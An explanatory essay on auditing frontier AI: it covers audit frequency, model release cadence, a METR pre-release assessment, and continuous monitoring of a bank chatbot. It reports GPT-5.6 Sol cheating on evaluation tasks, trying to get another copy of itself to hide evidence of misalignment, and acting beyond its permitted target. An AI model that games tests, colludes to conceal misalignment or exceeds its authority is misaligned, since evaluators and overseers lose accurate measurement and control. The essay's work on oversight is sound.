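Real tests often miss faults. If audits are a time *T* apart and each has an independent chance *d* of detecting the fault, the average delay is

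*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2)

On average, the first audit takes place half an interval after the fault appears, and the audit that detects it takes place 1/*d* − 1 intervals after that.

| Time between audits | Always detects the fault | Detects it half the time | Detects it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 6 months | 18 months | 9.5 years |
| A month | 15 days | 6.5 weeks | 9.5 months |
| A week | 3.5 days | 10.5 days | 9.5 weeks |
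| A day | 12 hours | 36 hours | 9.5 days |

A weekly test that detects a fault only one time in ten finds it sooner, on average, than a perfect yearly audit. But its false-alarm rate would have to be well below 10 percent, or an alarm would be weak evidence of a fault.

Frequent testing can make up for a weak test only if each round gives a new chance of finding the fault. If the bank's weekly questions never mention joint accounts, *d* is zero for a fault that affects only joint accounts, so the test will never find it. A yearly auditor who reads customers' complaints might find it on the first visit.

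Some faults also end before the next audit. Anthropic's routing fault of 2025 lasted 30 days, so a yearly audit on a random day would have had about an 8 percent chance of falling within that period. A weekly test would have run at least four times in that period, though the early tests would probably have missed such a small fault.

A yearly audit also looks slow compared with how often companies replaced their leading models in 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Claude Mythos Preview 61 days later, on 7 April, according to a comment on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. Mythos 5 followed on 9 June, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November.

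The gaps between these four versions were 63, 84 and 69 days, an average of 72. At that rate Anthropic would produce about five versions a year, and a yearly audit would examine one of them. A new version would wait an average of six months for a yearly audit, about two and a half times the average gap between versions. An audit keeps some value after a new version appears, because customers may keep using the older one for a while. But as Chauvin and colleagues point out, regulators who assess a system at the start tend to assume that the endpoint will keep serving the same model.

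### Inside a pre-release assessment

A one-off audit can draw on information that ordinary customers don't have. For METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, OpenAI provided the finished model, which is all a customer would have had, along with a version without safeguards and the model's raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). OpenAI also answered questions about risk and shared information about incidents inside the company.

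METR gave Sol a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model can complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass.

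The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. METR normally counts it as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR considered none of these figures robust.

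If an automated audit had set a limit of 40 hours, Sol would have passed or failed according to a rule about cheating written in advance. METR's evaluators could instead look at how Sol had cheated and decide that the measurement was unreliable. They used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement was reasonable, but it relied partly on figures from the company under assessment.

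In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR took some reassurance from this, arguing that a company that notices such open misbehaviour would probably also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. But a monitor that catches clumsy misbehaviour may still miss skilful misbehaviour. METR partly concedes this, saying it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It says that settling this question requires deep access to the company's internal systems and cannot be done with a traditional test before release.

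### What deployed outputs would not have shown

Sampling a public chatbot's answers can begin only after release, too late to inform the decision to release the model. The safeguards may also hide what the model could do without them. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 before its release found that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic therefore kept strict biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. Auditors who sampled Fable's answers might see only refusals, and would learn little about what someone could do by getting round the safeguards.

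Pre-release tests can also prevent a general release. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Epoch AI reports that sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well on several cybersecurity benchmarks. The findings about Mythos came from Anthropic's own tests, so an outside evaluator with similar access could help settle such disputes.

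Short pre-release tests leave many questions open. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to examine how the model might speed up AI research. It did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic's check on Mythos Preview before internal use lasted 24 hours. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card, the check missed the most concerning behaviours.

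The model can also change after the test. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the first announcement. The newer version completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Anyone who relied on the earlier result would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name.

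A published pre-release assessment may describe an earlier version of a model than the one released. METR (2026) used an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 for its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the model came out. METR directs readers to a newer assessment that draws on much more internal information.

Results from one version may be a poor guide to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond the target they have permission to act on when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An auditor who applied Sol's result to Astra would have been badly wrong. Astra's result comes from one test that OpenAI designed, so it does not show that Astra always respects limits.

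One solution is to repeat the in-depth assessment for every release. METR already does something like this at Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) combined ten business days of testing with scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. At five versions a year, the testing would take 50 business days for one line of models at one company. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also sets out a plan to periodically assess each company as a whole, instead of focusing on a single model.

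### Using cheap tests to trigger deeper audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose combining continuous and one-off audits. Software would continuously check things that change quickly, such as a model's outputs and settings. Auditors would periodically assess things that change more slowly, such as management and safety culture. A major release or serious incident would trigger a special review.

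Each finding would also include the conditions under which it is valid, and would expire automatically when they no longer hold. Readers would then not have to work out whether a January report still applies in March.

Suppose an auditor examines the bank's chatbot in January and finds that it gets 9 of 300 questions about fees wrong. The auditor also writes a second, equally difficult set of 300 questions and keeps it secret. In the report, the auditor states that the finding holds only while the model, system prompt and fees stay the same. Software then sends the chatbot a few short prompts every day and compares the replies with those recorded in January.

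On 2 March the replies change and stay different for four days. The software then sends the 300 reserved questions, and the chatbot gets 24 wrong. A gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred tries, so the software marks January's finding as expired. An auditor reads the 24 wrong answers and sees that most concern joint accounts.

Up to this point the auditor has needed only black-box access, a few dollars and perhaps two hours of work. To find the cause, the auditor asks the bank whether it edited the system prompt and the provider whether it changed the model. If both say no, the auditor needs either internal logs or access to the January version to ask it the same questions again.

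The middle step, in which the chatbot answers the reserved questions, keeps harmless changes from taking up the auditors' time. At the rate of change Chauvin and colleagues found, their 189 endpoints would produce about 160 alarms a year. If each alarm took one auditor ten working days, the work would require about seven full-time auditors.

The combined design would still miss some problems if auditors made assessments only after an alarm. A dangerous ability that was already present in January would not show up as a change in March. The bank could also dismiss the staff who correct the chatbot's mistakes without affecting the chatbot's answers for months. Auditors therefore need to make periodic assessments even when no test has raised an alarm.

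### Who investigates an alarm

In the bank's case, nobody has settled who must investigate the alarm. ETSI's named risk owner has the authority to spend money on a problem or accept the risk. At the bank, this person could check the system prompt but not inspect the provider's systems, and might end the investigation by accepting the risk. If a consumer group had raised the alarm, it could publish the result, but neither the bank nor the provider would necessarily have to investigate.

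The investigation also needs a deadline. If a weekly test detects a fault after three and a half days but the provider takes three months to explain it, customers may get wrong answers for longer than they would under a monthly audit with quick corrections. In ETSI's example of the sales forecaster, the company has eight days to correct the fault, but it chose that deadline itself. A contract could require the bank to repeat the test within a day, have people check the answers within a week and get an explanation from the provider within two weeks. The bank should warn customers or turn off the affected part of the chatbot while it waits.

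Access is the hardest problem, because the auditor may have no power to demand it. Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). METR had extensive information about GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the assessment as robust formal oversight. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which followed a pilot review of several companies, called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

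Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, while at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

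Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy. After an alarm, the purchase contract could give the auditor access to change records and earlier versions of the model. A large government department might be able to insist on these terms, but a small bank probably could not.
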